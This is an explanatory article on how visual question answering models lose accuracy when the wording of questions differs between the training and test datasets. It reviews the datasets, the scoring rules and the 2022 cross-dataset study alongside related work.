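# Sensitivity of visual question answering models to changes in question phrasing between training and test sets

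## How visual question answering models are trained and tested

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. Questions with different wording can have the same answer. If a photograph shows a dog with a Frisbee in its mouth, the answer to both "What kind of animal is this?" and "Who is holding the Frisbee?" is "dog". A model that learned to answer "dog" from questions like the first may fail to do so for questions like the second.

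In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on one collection of questions were less accurate on questions about chairs, dogs and cats from another. They suggest this happened because each collection has its own typical wording, which depends largely on how its makers gathered the questions.

### The task and the models

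*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its usual form, in which a system receives an image and a free-form question and returns an answer in natural language. The questions require very different abilities. "How many bikes are there?" requires detecting objects, while "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" also requires some knowledge of food. The answers are much less varied. In the paper's dataset, 89% of the answers about photographs are a single word, so many questions have the same answer.

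Short answers also made a simple kind of model possible. The best model in the 2015 paper turned the image and the question into lists of 1,024 numbers each, multiplied the two lists entry by entry, and fed the result to a small neural network. The network gave a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data, which covered about 83% of all training answers. A model that chooses from a fixed list like this is *discriminative*. The answer "dog" is one position on the list, and every training question with that answer adjusts the same position, however the question is worded.

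A *generative* model writes the answer word by word, so it is not limited to a fixed list of answers. Given an image I and a question q, a discriminative model computes a probability p(a | I, q) for every answer a on its list and returns the most probable one. A generative model computes the probability of an answer as the product p(w₁ | I, q) × p(w₂ | w₁, I, q) × ..., where w₁ is the first word, w₂ the second, and so on. Both calculations depend on q, and therefore on the exact wording of the question.

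By 2022, the standard way to train either kind of model had two stages. In *pretraining*, developers train the model on millions of captioned images, using general tasks such as predicting a hidden word in a caption or classifying whether a caption belongs to an image. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on the images, questions and answers of one VQA dataset. The only feedback at this stage is the correct answer, which doesn't indicate which words of the question should matter.

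Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues studied two models of this type, ViLBERT and ALBEF, each in a discriminative and a generative version. ViLBERT's pretraining used about 3 million image–caption pairs, and the larger version of ALBEF used about 14 million images. Both are vision-language models (VLMs), meaning they take images and text as input. Unlike these two, a *general-purpose VLM* learns from broad data, and people use it without fine-tuning it on a single VQA dataset.

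### Where the questions come from

Most of the evidence on question wording involves four datasets: VQAv2, Visual Genome (VG), GQA and VizWiz. All four contain photographs with questions and answers, but each dataset's makers obtained the questions differently.

The questions in VQAv2 come from the original VQA dataset of 2015. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues showed photographs to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to stump a "smart robot" that could supposedly name every object in the scene and recognise colours, textures and facial expressions. Workers had to write a question that the robot would probably fail to answer but that anyone looking at the picture could answer easily. The researchers also tried a toddler and an alien in pilot runs, but workers wrote the most varied questions for the robot. These instructions gave workers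 little reason to ask directly what an object was, which may be why so many VQA questions ask about objects indirectly, through what people are doing with them.

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) turned this collection into VQAv2 by finding second images for the existing questions. Workers saw a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found no such photograph for 22% of the questions. VQAv2 has about 1.1 million image–question pairs. The procedure changed the mix of answers but not the wording of the questions.

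Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) also relied on crowd workers for *Visual Genome*, but under stricter rules. Workers had to begin each question with who, what, where, when, why, how or which, although the paper's statistics on the finished dataset omit "which". The researchers excluded yes/no questions, which make up 38% of the questions about photographs in the original VQA dataset. Some workers looked at a whole image and wrote eight question–answer pairs, using at least three of the question words. Others received one region of the image with a short description and wrote a single pair. The description "yellow fire hydrant", for example, led to "What color is the fire hydrant?" A description like "man jumping over a fire hydrant" leads just as easily to "Who is jumping over the fire hydrant?", which has no word such as "person" to indicate the type of answer. Region questions were cheaper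 and more factual but less diverse than whole-image questions.

A computer program wrote the questions in *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019). Hudson and Manning started from the scene graphs in Visual Genome, which list the objects in a picture, the attributes of each object (an apple is red) and the relations between objects (a girl is eating a cake). They cleaned up these labels and sorted them into a hierarchy with 60 categories and subcategories, such as animals and fruits. Their program goes through each graph, picks one of 524 sentence patterns at random and fills in the blanks. One type of pattern asks which member of a category is present, as in "What kind of fruit is on the table?", so its questions always contain a category word like "fruit" or "animal". Another starts from a relation and asks for the object at the other end, as in "What is the small girl wearing?"

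Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of GQA's question patterns by hand and derived the other 274 from questions in the original VQA dataset by replacing specific words with blanks, so GQA's wording is not wholly artificial. Its questions are still longer than those in VQAv2, averaging 7.9 words against 6.2. By their count, 52% of GQA questions are compositional, meaning that they combine several steps of reasoning, compared with 3% in VQAv2.

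VizWiz is the only one of the four whose questions come from people who needed the answers. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, built it from photographs that blind people took with a phone app and the spoken questions they recorded about them. Crowd workers transcribed the recordings. The most common question is "What is this?" Others begin with "Hi", "Okay" or "Please", and some lack their opening words because the recording started late, as in "Sell by or use by date of this carton of milk". In 28% of cases the question cannot be answered from the photograph, often because the photograph is blurred or misses the object.

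The table below shows the four datasets as Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues used them. The last two columns give the length of the answer list they chose for discriminative models and the share of training questions whose answer is on it.

| Dataset | Training questions | Reference answers per question | One-word answers | Length of answer list | Training questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
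| VQAv2 | 443,757 | 10 | 89% | 3,129 | 98% |
| GQA | 943,000 | 1 | 81% | 1,533 | nearly 100% |
| VG | 868,259 | 1 | 57% | 3,449 | 77% |
| VizWiz | 20,523 | 10 | 67% | 3,112 | 97% |

### Question formats and answer classes

An *answer class* is the set of all questions in a dataset that share one correct answer, such as "dog". A *question format* is a recurring wording and structure, such as "What kind of furniture is ...?" Each way of gathering questions favours some formats, and a few formats can dominate a single answer class. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues read samples and found that VQAv2's training questions about chairs mostly run "What is ... sitting on?", while GQA's mostly run "What kind of furniture is ...?" For dogs and cats, GQA mostly has "What animal ...?" or "What kind of animal ...?", while Visual Genome has questions like "What is on the leash?"

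In these examples, "furniture" and "animal" are *category words*, which are words in the question that name the broader class of the answer. They help considerably, because someone who hears "What kind of animal ...?" can rule out every answer that is not an animal before looking at the picture.

The *response format* is the kind of answer a question asks for, which can be open-ended, yes/no or multiple choice. "Is this a dog?" and "What kind of animal is this?" can be about the same animal, but the answer to the first is "yes", so it belongs to a different answer class. The original VQA dataset offered its questions both as an open-ended task and as a multiple-choice task with 18 options.

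Rewording a question can change its format with or without changing the information it gives the model. For example, "Which animal is holding the Frisbee?" is a *paraphrase* of "What kind of animal is holding the Frisbee?", a rewording that keeps the question's meaning and correct answer. If the photograph shows a dog, the answer to "What is holding the Frisbee?" is still "dog", but the question no longer specifies that the answer is an animal. If a model fails on the paraphrase, the unfamiliar wording is a likely cause. A failure on the version without "animal" is harder to interpret, because that question is also less informative.

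### Scoring

People word their answers differently too, so the makers of the VQA dataset collected ten answers to each question from ten different workers. A model's answer earns

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1).

Suppose seven annotators answered "dog" to the Frisbee question, two answered "puppy" and one answered "retriever". The answer "dog" scores min(7/3, 1) = 1, "puppy" scores 2/3 and "retriever" scores 1/3. The answer "animal" scores 0 because nobody gave it.

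The official evaluation also leaves out each annotator in turn and averages the ten results, to make machine scores comparable with human ones. For "puppy", eight of the ten rounds still contain both matching annotators and two contain only one, which gives (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. By the same arithmetic, one match scores 0.3, three score 0.9, and four or more score 1, so Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues write the rule as min(1, 0.3 × count). Before comparing answers, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the evaluation code puts everything in lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and converts number words to digits. It does not recognise synonyms.

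GQA and VG have only one reference answer per question, so the same researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after similar clean-up. If the reference is "dog", the answer "puppy" is marked wrong. They scored only the model's first choice. They considered it impractical, for uses such as helping blind people, to give credit whenever the right answer was among the model's five best guesses.

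### Testing within and across datasets

*In-distribution testing* uses held-out questions from the dataset the model was fine-tuned on. *Out-of-distribution testing* uses questions from a different dataset, with no further training. GQA-to-VG means fine-tuning on GQA and testing on VG, and GQA-to-GQA is the corresponding in-distribution test. VG had no official training and test sets, so Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues split it at random, 60% for training and 40% for testing, with no image in both sets.

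A model can get a high in-distribution score by exploiting patterns in the questions and answers instead of using the image. Goyal and colleagues point out that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy, because the workers who wrote the questions could see the photograph, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. The *answer prior* is how often each answer occurs in training for a given type of question. A model that never saw the images scored 48% on the original dataset by exploiting such regularities, and 41% on the balanced version without retraining.

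The answer prior is an example of a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test. Held-out questions from the same dataset contain the same cue, so in-distribution accuracy reflects use of the shortcut as well as real ability.

Dependence on question format is a different problem from reliance on an answer prior. A model that answers "2" whenever a question starts with "How many" relies on the answer prior. If a model recognises the dog in a photograph but gives the right answer only when the question contains the word "animal", it depends on the format. In a dataset, an answer prior concerns the distribution of answers for a given type of question, P(answer | question type), while format dependence concerns the distribution of wordings for a given answer, P(question format | answer). Goyal and colleagues balanced the answer distribution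 with their second images, and Hudson and Manning did so for GQA by discarding questions with over-common answers, which reduced 22 million questions to 1.7 million. Neither team set out to balance the question formats, so a dataset with well-balanced answers can still have nearly all its "dog" questions in one or two formats.

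## Finding the failure by testing on a second dataset

Testing on held-out questions from the fine-tuning dataset cannot show that a model depends on question format, because those questions have the same formats as the training questions. To find the failure, researchers need questions that someone else collected in a different way, which are easiest to get from a second dataset.

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (also circulated as *Rethinking Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*). They fine-tuned models on four datasets, tested each model on all four, worked out which answers accounted for the lost accuracy, and read some of the questions that the models got wrong. They wanted to measure the drop in accuracy and find its causes in general. Question wording came up only when they read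 these questions, as one of several possible causes.

### Testing every model on every dataset

The researchers fine-tuned the discriminative and generative versions of ViLBERT and ALBEF on the training questions of VQAv2, GQA, VG and VizWiz separately, then tested each fine-tuned model on the validation questions of all four datasets. This gave 16 accuracies for each version, four in-distribution and 12 out-of-distribution. If a model had learned the general skill of answering questions about images, changing the dataset should have made little difference to its accuracy.

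It made a large difference. The table gives some of the accuracies for generative ALBEF, pretrained on 14 million images.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | VQAv2 | 72.1% |
| VQAv2 | GQA | 50.1% |
| GQA | GQA | 64.2% |
| GQA | VG | 22.8% |
| VG | VG | 44.6% |

There are two ways to calculate a drop from these numbers. A *same-test comparison* keeps the test questions fixed and changes the fine-tuning data. On VG's questions, the model fine-tuned on VG scores 44.6% and the model fine-tuned on GQA scores 22.8%, a difference of 21.8 points. A *same-model comparison* keeps the model fixed and changes the test questions. The model fine-tuned on GQA scores 64.2% on GQA and 22.8% on VG, a difference of 41.4 points. The larger figure contains the smaller one:

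64.2 − 22.8 = (64.2 − 44.6) + (44.6 − 22.8) = 19.6 + 21.8.

The 19.6 points are the gap between the two in-distribution scores. VG's questions are harder than GQA's, or are scored more strictly, even for a model fine-tuned on VG. Only the other 21.8 points come from fine-tuning on GQA instead of VG. The distinction matters because Agrawal and colleagues used same-test comparisons for their main results but same-model comparisons for their examples of question wording.

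In same-test comparisons, accuracy dropped for every model on every dataset. The smallest drop was 5.3 points, for generative ALBEF fine-tuned on VQAv2 and tested on VG. On VizWiz the drops ranged from 23.7 to 40.7 points, but many of its photographs are blurred or badly framed, so wording is only one of several differences. Models fine-tuned on VQAv2 lost the least when tested on other datasets. The researchers suspect this is because VQAv2 is the most similar to the other three. The amount of data does not explain it, since VG is larger.

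Pretraining on captioned images raised accuracy in 87 of 96 comparisons with models trained without it, but did not remove the problem. For generative ALBEF, the first 4 million images raised accuracy by a median of 4.9 points, and the next 10 million added a median of only 0.6.

### The same test on other models

The accuracies above are for ViLBERT and ALBEF, which date from 2019 and 2021. By March 2023, the best models had passed 84% on VQAv2, according to conference slides by Agrawal and colleagues. Researchers have still found cross-dataset gaps with other models and datasets.

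*All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022) has a similar table that includes COCOQA, another VQA dataset. A model trained on VQAv2 scored 68.8% on VQAv2 and 35.9% on COCOQA. A model trained on COCOQA scored 70.3% on COCOQA and 11.7% on VQAv2.

More recently, in *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a generative VLM from Google with about 3 billion parameters. It scored 86.3% on VQAv2's questions after fine-tuning on VQAv2 and 65.0% after fine-tuning on GQA. Some of this 21-point gap may come from the amount of data, because they used only a tenth of GQA's training questions. Fine-tuning on GQA still helped, since the model scored 54.4% on VQAv2 without fine-tuning.

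The same experiment also shows how much the two kinds of comparison can differ. The PaliGemma model fine-tuned on GQA scored 67.0% on GQA and 65.0% on VQAv2. Looking at this model alone, the 2-point drop would suggest that it had transferred almost perfectly.

Researchers still test across pairs of datasets. *From Source Bias to Target Evidence* (November 2026) covers every ordered pair of five VQA datasets, including one of medical pathology images. For each new question, the system retrieves labelled examples from the first dataset of the pair.

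### Which answers account for the drop

An overall drop of 20 points gives no hint of its cause. To find out more, Agrawal and colleagues broke it down by answer class. They kept only the classes that the fine-tuning and test datasets had in common, so that a model could not fail merely because it had never had a chance to learn the answer. They then ranked the remaining classes by *weighted drop*. For an answer class c with n test questions,

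weighted drop(c) = n × (in-distribution accuracy on c − out-of-distribution accuracy on c).

Both accuracies are for the same test questions. For GQA-to-VG, the first accuracy is for the model fine-tuned on VG, and the second is for the model fine-tuned on GQA.

In a hypothetical example, VG's test set has 10,000 questions with the answer "white" and 1,000 with the answer "dog". On "white", the model fine-tuned on VG gets 60% right and the one fine-tuned on GQA gets 40%, so the weighted drop is 10,000 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 2,000 fewer correct answers. On "dog", the accuracies are 70% and 25%, so the weighted drop is 1,000 × (0.70 − 0.25) = 450. "White" ranks above "dog", even though accuracy falls more than twice as much on "dog".

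The sum of the weighted drops, divided by the total number of questions, is the overall drop on the shared answers. The ranking therefore identifies the answers that most affect the total score. It is less suited to finding a severe failure on a less common answer, which might be a sign that the model depends on wording. An unweighted ranking would place such answers higher, but it would also do so for answers with so few questions that their accuracy changes a lot by chance.

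Finally, the researchers took the 30 classes with the largest weighted drops and read 20 randomly chosen failures. They did not specify whether they read 20 per class or 20 in total. They read answers from two models, discriminative ViLBERT and generative ALBEF, but all their published examples come from ViLBERT.

Few of the top-ranked classes are objects. Agrawal and colleagues published the five highest classes for each of the 12 out-of-distribution pairs and five models (counting two implementations of discriminative ViLBERT), which makes 60 lists. "Yes" and "no", directions such as "left" and "bottom", colours, and numbers fill about three quarters of the places in these lists, and all of the places for VizWiz-to-VQAv2.

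Many of these drops have explanations unrelated to question format. On GQA questions whose answer is "no", the model was 24 points less accurate when fine-tuned on VQAv2 than when fine-tuned on GQA. These questions typically require several steps in GQA, like "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?", but are simpler in VQAv2, like "Is the TV turned on?" The researchers attributed this drop to weak reasoning. They had no explanation for the drops on colours, which were among the largest whenever the model was fine-tuned on GQA. The model then failed on simple questions like "What color are the pepperonis?", and it also did badly on colours in GQA.

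Among the objects the researchers used to illustrate the effect of wording, "chair" appears in two of the 60 lists, both for discriminative ALBEF tested on GQA, "dog" appears in three, all for GQA-to-VizWiz, and "cat" and "pizza" appear in none. The results for "dog" would fit models depending on the word "animal" in the question, because the most common VizWiz question is "What is this?", but the poor photographs could also be responsible. In GQA-to-VG, performance falls most for "trees", which is in the top five for all five models, but the researchers did not discuss how its questions are worded.

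### Objects whose questions are worded differently

When Agrawal and colleagues read the failures, they noticed that some answers go with one kind of question in the fine-tuning data and another kind in the test data. They gave examples for four objects, all from discriminative ViLBERT.

| Answer | Typical questions in fine-tuning | Questions in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | VQAv2: "What is ... sitting on?" | GQA: "What kind of furniture is ...?" | Accuracy falls from 48% to 38% |
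| dog | GQA: "What animal ...?", "What kind of animal ...?" | VG: "Who is holding the Frisbee?", "What is on the leash?" | Accuracy falls by 47 points |
| cat | GQA: "What animal ...?", "What kind of animal ...?" | VG: "Who is ...?", "What is ...?" | Accuracy falls by 43 points |
| pizza | VG: "What food is this?", "What's in the box?", and questions about what a man is eating or what is on a plate | VQAv2: "What snack is this?", "What recipe this will become?", "What's in the bowl" | Answers "pineapple", "cheese" and "tomato sauce" |

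The drops for "chair", "dog" and "cat" each compare one model's scores on two test sets, so they include any difference in difficulty between the sets. The model fine-tuned on GQA scored 47 points lower on "dog" with VG's questions than with GQA's. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how a model fine-tuned on VG does on VG's dog questions. If that model also does badly, the questions may be hard, for instance because the dogs in the images are small or partly hidden.

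The researchers' re-implementation of discriminative ViLBERT, fine-tuned on GQA, scored 52.3% on GQA and 39.2% on VG for questions whose answers both datasets share, an average drop of about 13 points. The drops for "dog" and "cat" are more than three times as large, so they need explaining. Those two results come from the original version of ViLBERT, but the researchers did not expect the two versions to differ much.

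The 10-point drop on "chair" is, on its own, weak evidence for an effect of question format. On all the answers that VQAv2 and GQA share, the re-implemented model fine-tuned on VQAv2 scored 71.7% on VQAv2 and 48.5% on GQA, a drop of about 23 points, which is more than twice as large. GQA's scoring is also stricter than VQAv2's, which may account for part of the drop on "chair".

The chair example does avoid a weakness of the animal examples. VG's questions about dogs and cats often lack the word "animal", which makes them less informative as well as unfamiliar. "Who is holding the Frisbee?" suggests a person. A model might do worse on such questions whatever it had learned from. For chairs, the test questions contain the category word "furniture", which should help, but accuracy still fell. The chair example's advantage is not clear-cut, though, because "sitting on" also narrows down the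 answer considerably.

For pizza, there are three questions and the model's answers, but no accuracies. "What snack is this?" comes closest to a pure change of wording. The fine-tuning data had "What food is this?", and replacing "food" with "snack" was enough to get "pineapple", at least if the photograph was an ordinary one. The failure on "What's in the bowl" is hard to explain by question format, since the model had seen "What's in the box?" with the answer "pizza". The researchers suggest that the model may not have expected a pizza in a bowl, in which case the problem would be unusual content. "What recipe this will become?" is ungrammatical and implies that the dish is unfinished, so "cheese" may have been a fair description of the picture. All three wrong answers are common pizza ingredients, which suggests that the model did use the image.

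### Answers of the wrong type

In some other cases the model's answer did not even fit the question. Agrawal and colleagues gave three examples from discriminative ViLBERT fine-tuned on VG:

- To "Is the person who is cutting these carrots right handed or left handed?", it answered "woman".
- To "Are there more blue or black shirts?", it answered "rolled up".
- To "What type of apple is shown?", it answered "1 on right".

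"Woman" could correctly describe the person cutting the carrots, but the question asks for a choice between "right" and "left". The researchers concluded that the model did not seem to understand the question's structure. Since VG's makers required every question to begin with a word such as "what" or "where", a model fine-tuned on VG had little chance to learn what kind of answer to give to "Is the person ... or ...?" or "Are there more ... or ...?"

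That explanation does not work for the apple question, because questions beginning with "what" are common in VG. "1 on right" looks like an answer to "Which apple?", as though the words "What type of" had no effect on the model.

A model that answers "woman" to a left-or-right question gives the wrong kind of answer. The failure with dogs is different, because a model that doesn't answer "dog" to "What is on the leash?" may still give the right kind of answer by naming a thing or another animal. In both cases, the fine-tuning data had few questions like the one in the test.

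### The researchers' conjecture

Agrawal and colleagues observed that, for some answers with poor out-of-distribution accuracy, a few question formats dominate the fine-tuning data and different formats dominate the test data. They conjectured that models are "likely overfitting to such dominant formats" and therefore fail when the format changes. They list this as one of four main potential causes of the drop in accuracy, along with poor reasoning, reliance on answer priors and overly strict scoring.

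The researchers based this observation on reading samples. They did not count the formats in any answer class, so they had no estimate of P(question format | answer) for either dataset. With such counts, they could have checked whether the classes whose formats change most also lose the most accuracy, as they did for answer frequency. They also did not say how many of the 30 classes fit the explanation, and they did not reword any of the questions that the model got wrong, which would have been the most direct test of the conjecture.

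Agrawal and colleagues were less cautious when they later presented the study at a conference in 2023. Their slide listed "Overfitting to question format" among the problems that future models should fix, without marking the explanation as a conjecture. Next to it, they put a "45% accuracy drop" for the animal questions in GQA and VG, which matches the average of the drops for "dog" and "cat".

Huang and colleagues have since measured how far the questions in several datasets lie from those in VQAv2. They used a model to turn each question into a list of numbers z and calculated its *Mahalanobis distance* from VQAv2's training questions,

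d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the average of the training questions and Σ describes how they vary around it. A question is far away if it differs from the average in ways in which the training questions seldom differ from each other. They did the same for images.

The distance from VQAv2 grew faster for questions than for images between variants of VQAv2 and more remote datasets such as VizWiz. Accuracy fell as either distance grew, but the correlation was somewhat stronger for images (−0.74) than for questions (−0.63). The measure does not separate wording from content. Some of the remote datasets contain questions that are about text in the image or require outside knowledge, and these would be far from VQAv2's questions however they were worded. Because Huang and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, their results do not show whether differences in format within a class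 like "dog" cause the errors.

### How new the finding was

Agrawal and colleagues believed they were the first to report overfitting to question formats. This is true only if the finding is defined narrowly, because others had already shown that VQA models are sensitive to wording.

The most important earlier work is *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which Agrawal and colleagues do not cite. Shah and colleagues had people reword about 40,000 VQAv2 questions without changing the answers, and found the best models of the time "notoriously brittle" to the new wordings. They too believed they were the first to study how well VQA models handle variations in wording. *Learning by Abstraction* (2019) introduced a split of GQA whose test questions follow sentence patterns missing from training. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan,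 2022), published two months before the study of ViLBERT and ALBEF, included rephrasing among six tests of VQA models. Agrawal and colleagues cite it as a test of specific, controlled changes.

In *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2018) argued that a model can exploit how a dataset's questions and answers are phrased, and that this hurts its performance on other datasets. To show how distinctive the phrasing is, they trained a small neural network to tell whether an example came from the original VQA dataset or from Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset whose questions mostly begin with words like "what" and "where". The network was 52.3% accurate when given only the image and 76.3% accurate when given only the question, compared with 50% for guessing. Yes/no questions, which only VQA had, made the task easier, but the network still reached 69.7% without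 them.

Chao and colleagues also measured the drop in accuracy between the two datasets, leaving out VQA's yes/no questions. A model trained on Visual7W scored 65.7% on Visual7W and 28.1% on VQA, compared with 55.6% on VQA for a model trained on VQA. But the tests were multiple-choice, and the wrong options differed between the datasets even more than the questions did. The network could identify the dataset from the wrong options alone 95.8% of the time, so the drop cannot be attributed to the wording of the questions.

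None of these earlier researchers grouped questions by their answer and compared the formats in each group. Shah and colleagues showed that a new wording can change a model's answer, but did not connect this to the wordings the model had seen for that answer in training. Chao and colleagues connected wording to training data, but only for whole datasets. Agrawal and colleagues then suggested that a model can learn an answer like "dog" together with the few question formats it usually appears with, and lose much of its accuracy on that answer when another dataset uses different formats.

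## Ruling out other causes of the drop

A model fine-tuned on GQA can lose accuracy on VG for reasons other than question wording. The right answer may be missing from the model's list of possible answers or rare in its training data. VG's questions may require harder reasoning, its photographs may look different, and correct answers may be scored as wrong. Agrawal and colleagues (2022) measured only effects related to answers and scoring. They left differences in questions and images to future work, so the drop that remains after their checks is not necessarily due to wording.

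### Missing and rare answers

The researchers measured how much a fixed answer list limits a discriminative model by calculating the highest score it could reach if it got every question right whose answer is on the list. On VG, that maximum is 44.8% with GQA's list of 1,533 answers and 74.2% with VG's own list. More than half of VG's questions are therefore impossible for a discriminative model fine-tuned on GQA to answer correctly, however they are worded.

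For every pair of datasets, the models scored at least 21.5 points below the highest possible score. A repeat of the comparison used only questions whose answers are on both datasets' lists. On the VG questions in this group, discriminative ViLBERT scored 59.6% after fine-tuning on VG and 39.2% after fine-tuning on GQA. Missing answers cannot explain this gap of 20.4 points.

A generative model has no answer list, but it is unlikely to write an answer that it rarely or never saw in fine-tuning. The table shows how much the drop for generative ALBEF changes when only shared answers count. Each drop compares results on the same test set. The third column gives the limit for discriminative models.

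| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Highest possible score with a fixed list | Drop on all questions | Drop on shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | VG | 44.8% | 21.8 points | 14.3 points |
| VG | GQA | 62.4% | 40.6 points | 18.4 points |
| VG | VQAv2 | 52.7% | 38.7 points | 9.6 points |
| VQAv2 | VG | 65.1% | 5.4 points | 5.4 points |
| GQA | VQAv2 | 73.5% | 21.8 points | 15.1 points |
| VQAv2 | GQA | 96.7% | 14.1 points | 14.1 points |

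Missing answers matter most for models fine-tuned on VG, which has no yes/no questions. When these models are tested on VQAv2, excluding "yes" and "no" answers shrinks the drop from 38.7 to 9.6 points.

Answers missing from GQA's list also account for most of the overall drop in GQA-to-VG. At most 44.8% of VG's questions have an answer that both datasets share, so the 14.3-point drop on those questions contributes at most 0.448 × 14.3 ≈ 6.4 points to the total of 21.8. The remaining drop, at least 15 points, comes from questions whose answers GQA's list lacks. Models could still depend heavily on question format for shared answers such as "dog", but that can explain only a small part of the overall drop.

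An answer can be on both lists and still be much rarer in one dataset. To test whether this affects the drop, the researchers ranked the shared answers once by weighted drop and once by how much more common each answer was in the in-distribution fine-tuning data than in the out-of-distribution data. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For GQA-to-VG, it was between 0.43 and 0.45 for all four models. Across all pairs of datasets, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.57.

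Accuracy therefore tends to fall more on rare answers, but the correlation probably overstates the effect. The weighted drop grows with the number of test questions, and an answer with many questions in VG's test set usually has many in its fine-tuning set too, so common answers would rank high on both lists even if accuracy fell equally on every answer.

### Answer priors

Two datasets can also have different answer priors. Agrawal and colleagues read the failures and found that ViLBERT fine-tuned on VQAv2 often answered "2" to VG questions whose answer was "1". When fine-tuned on VG, it sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection, even though the skateboarder was not wearing one.

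To measure this reliance on answer priors, they used VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors"), a dataset that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) had created in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by rearranging the original VQA dataset and VQAv2. Agrawal's team grouped questions that had the same first few words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if both answers are "white", while "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black" goes into another. They then put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set, which changes the most common answers but keeps the mix of images the same. In the version based on the original dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

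The models of the time lost about half their accuracy or somewhat less. The widely used Stacked Attention Network scored 52.0% on VQAv2 and 25.0% on its VQA-CP version. Newer models did little better in the 2022 study. The versions of ViLBERT and ALBEF lost between 21.8 and 25.6 points. The most accurate of these, generative ALBEF pretrained on 14 million images, fell from 72.1% to 49.6%. CF-VQA, an older type of model designed to counter such biases, lost only 9.9 points.

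These results show that accuracy can drop by more than 20 points without any change in the images or in who wrote the questions. But answer priors may not be the only cause, because VQA-CP also changes which question openings go with each answer. If all the "What color is the ...?" questions with the answer "black" are in the test set, "black" is the answer in training only to questions that begin differently. The model could fail because it tends to answer "white" after "What color is the", or because it has learned to answer "black" only after other openings. Answer priors are the more likely explanation, since the openings often differ only slightly, as "What color is the" and "What color are the" do, but VQA-CP cannot fully separate the two causes.

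The same ambiguity affects the dog examples. If nearly all the "Who is ...?" questions in a model's fine-tuning data have answers like "man" or "woman", the model may answer "man" to "Who is holding the Frisbee?" because of the answer prior for "who". Agrawal and colleagues did not publish the model's wrong answers for dogs, which would have helped show whether this happened.

### Harder reasoning

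Agrawal and colleagues attributed many failures on GQA to weak reasoning, including failures on questions whose answer is "left", "right" or "no". GQA's left/right questions include "Is the cheese to the right or to the left of the empty plate?", while VQAv2's include "Which hand is the man holding up?" The researchers based this explanation on reading examples, as they did for question format, and did not measure how much of the drop weak reasoning causes.

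Harder reasoning is a good explanation for the drop when models are fine-tuned on VQAv2 and tested on GQA, but a poor one when they are fine-tuned on GQA and tested on VG. About half of GQA's questions require several reasoning steps, so a model fine-tuned on them should be able to handle the reasoning in a VG question like "What is on the leash?"

### Different photographs

Poor photographs may explain some of the drop on VizWiz, but different images are a much weaker explanation for "dog" and "cat" in GQA-to-VG, because GQA takes its images from Visual Genome (VG). GQA's training set has 72,140 images and VG has about 108,000, so if the researchers split VG independently of GQA, roughly two thirds of VG's test photographs were also in GQA's training set. Having seen a photograph before should help a model. The questions in the two datasets may still be about different dogs, for instance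 if VG's questions about small image regions are more often about dogs in the background.

Zhang, Maidment and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels*, measured how far apart the datasets are. They turned images and questions into lists of numbers and calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD),

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

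where k is a measure of similarity, x and x′ come from one dataset, and y and y′ come from the other. The result is 0 if items from different datasets are as similar to each other as items from the same dataset.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for image content was 0.03 between VG and GQA, compared with 0.22 between VG and VizWiz. Questions were compared separately on meaning and on syntax, using syntactic features such as question length and the number of prepositions. In syntax, VG was 0.44 from GQA, but only 0.27 from VizWiz and 0.16 from VQAv2. Because VG and GQA have very similar photographs but unusually different question syntax, GQA-to-VG is one of the better pairs for studying question wording.

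### Changing the questions and the images separately

Zhang and colleagues also changed one part of a dataset at a time, using CLEVR, which pairs computer-generated pictures of simple shapes with questions written by a program. A language model paraphrased the questions, and an image model redrew the pictures in one of two artistic styles while preserving the colours. The researchers then tested models trained on the original CLEVR. LXMERT, a pretrained model similar to ViLBERT, scored 94.8% on the original questions and images, 53.4% with paraphrased questions, and 50.6% or 58.0% with restyled images, depending on the style.

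By these numbers, new wordings hurt performance about as much as a new visual style did. However, the paraphrasing model was trained on pairs of duplicate Quora questions, which are unlike CLEVR's long, exact questions about shapes. If a paraphrase left out a detail such as "small" or "left of", the correct answer could change. The researchers describe a manual check of the restyled images but not of the paraphrases, so part of the 41-point drop may come from faulty questions.

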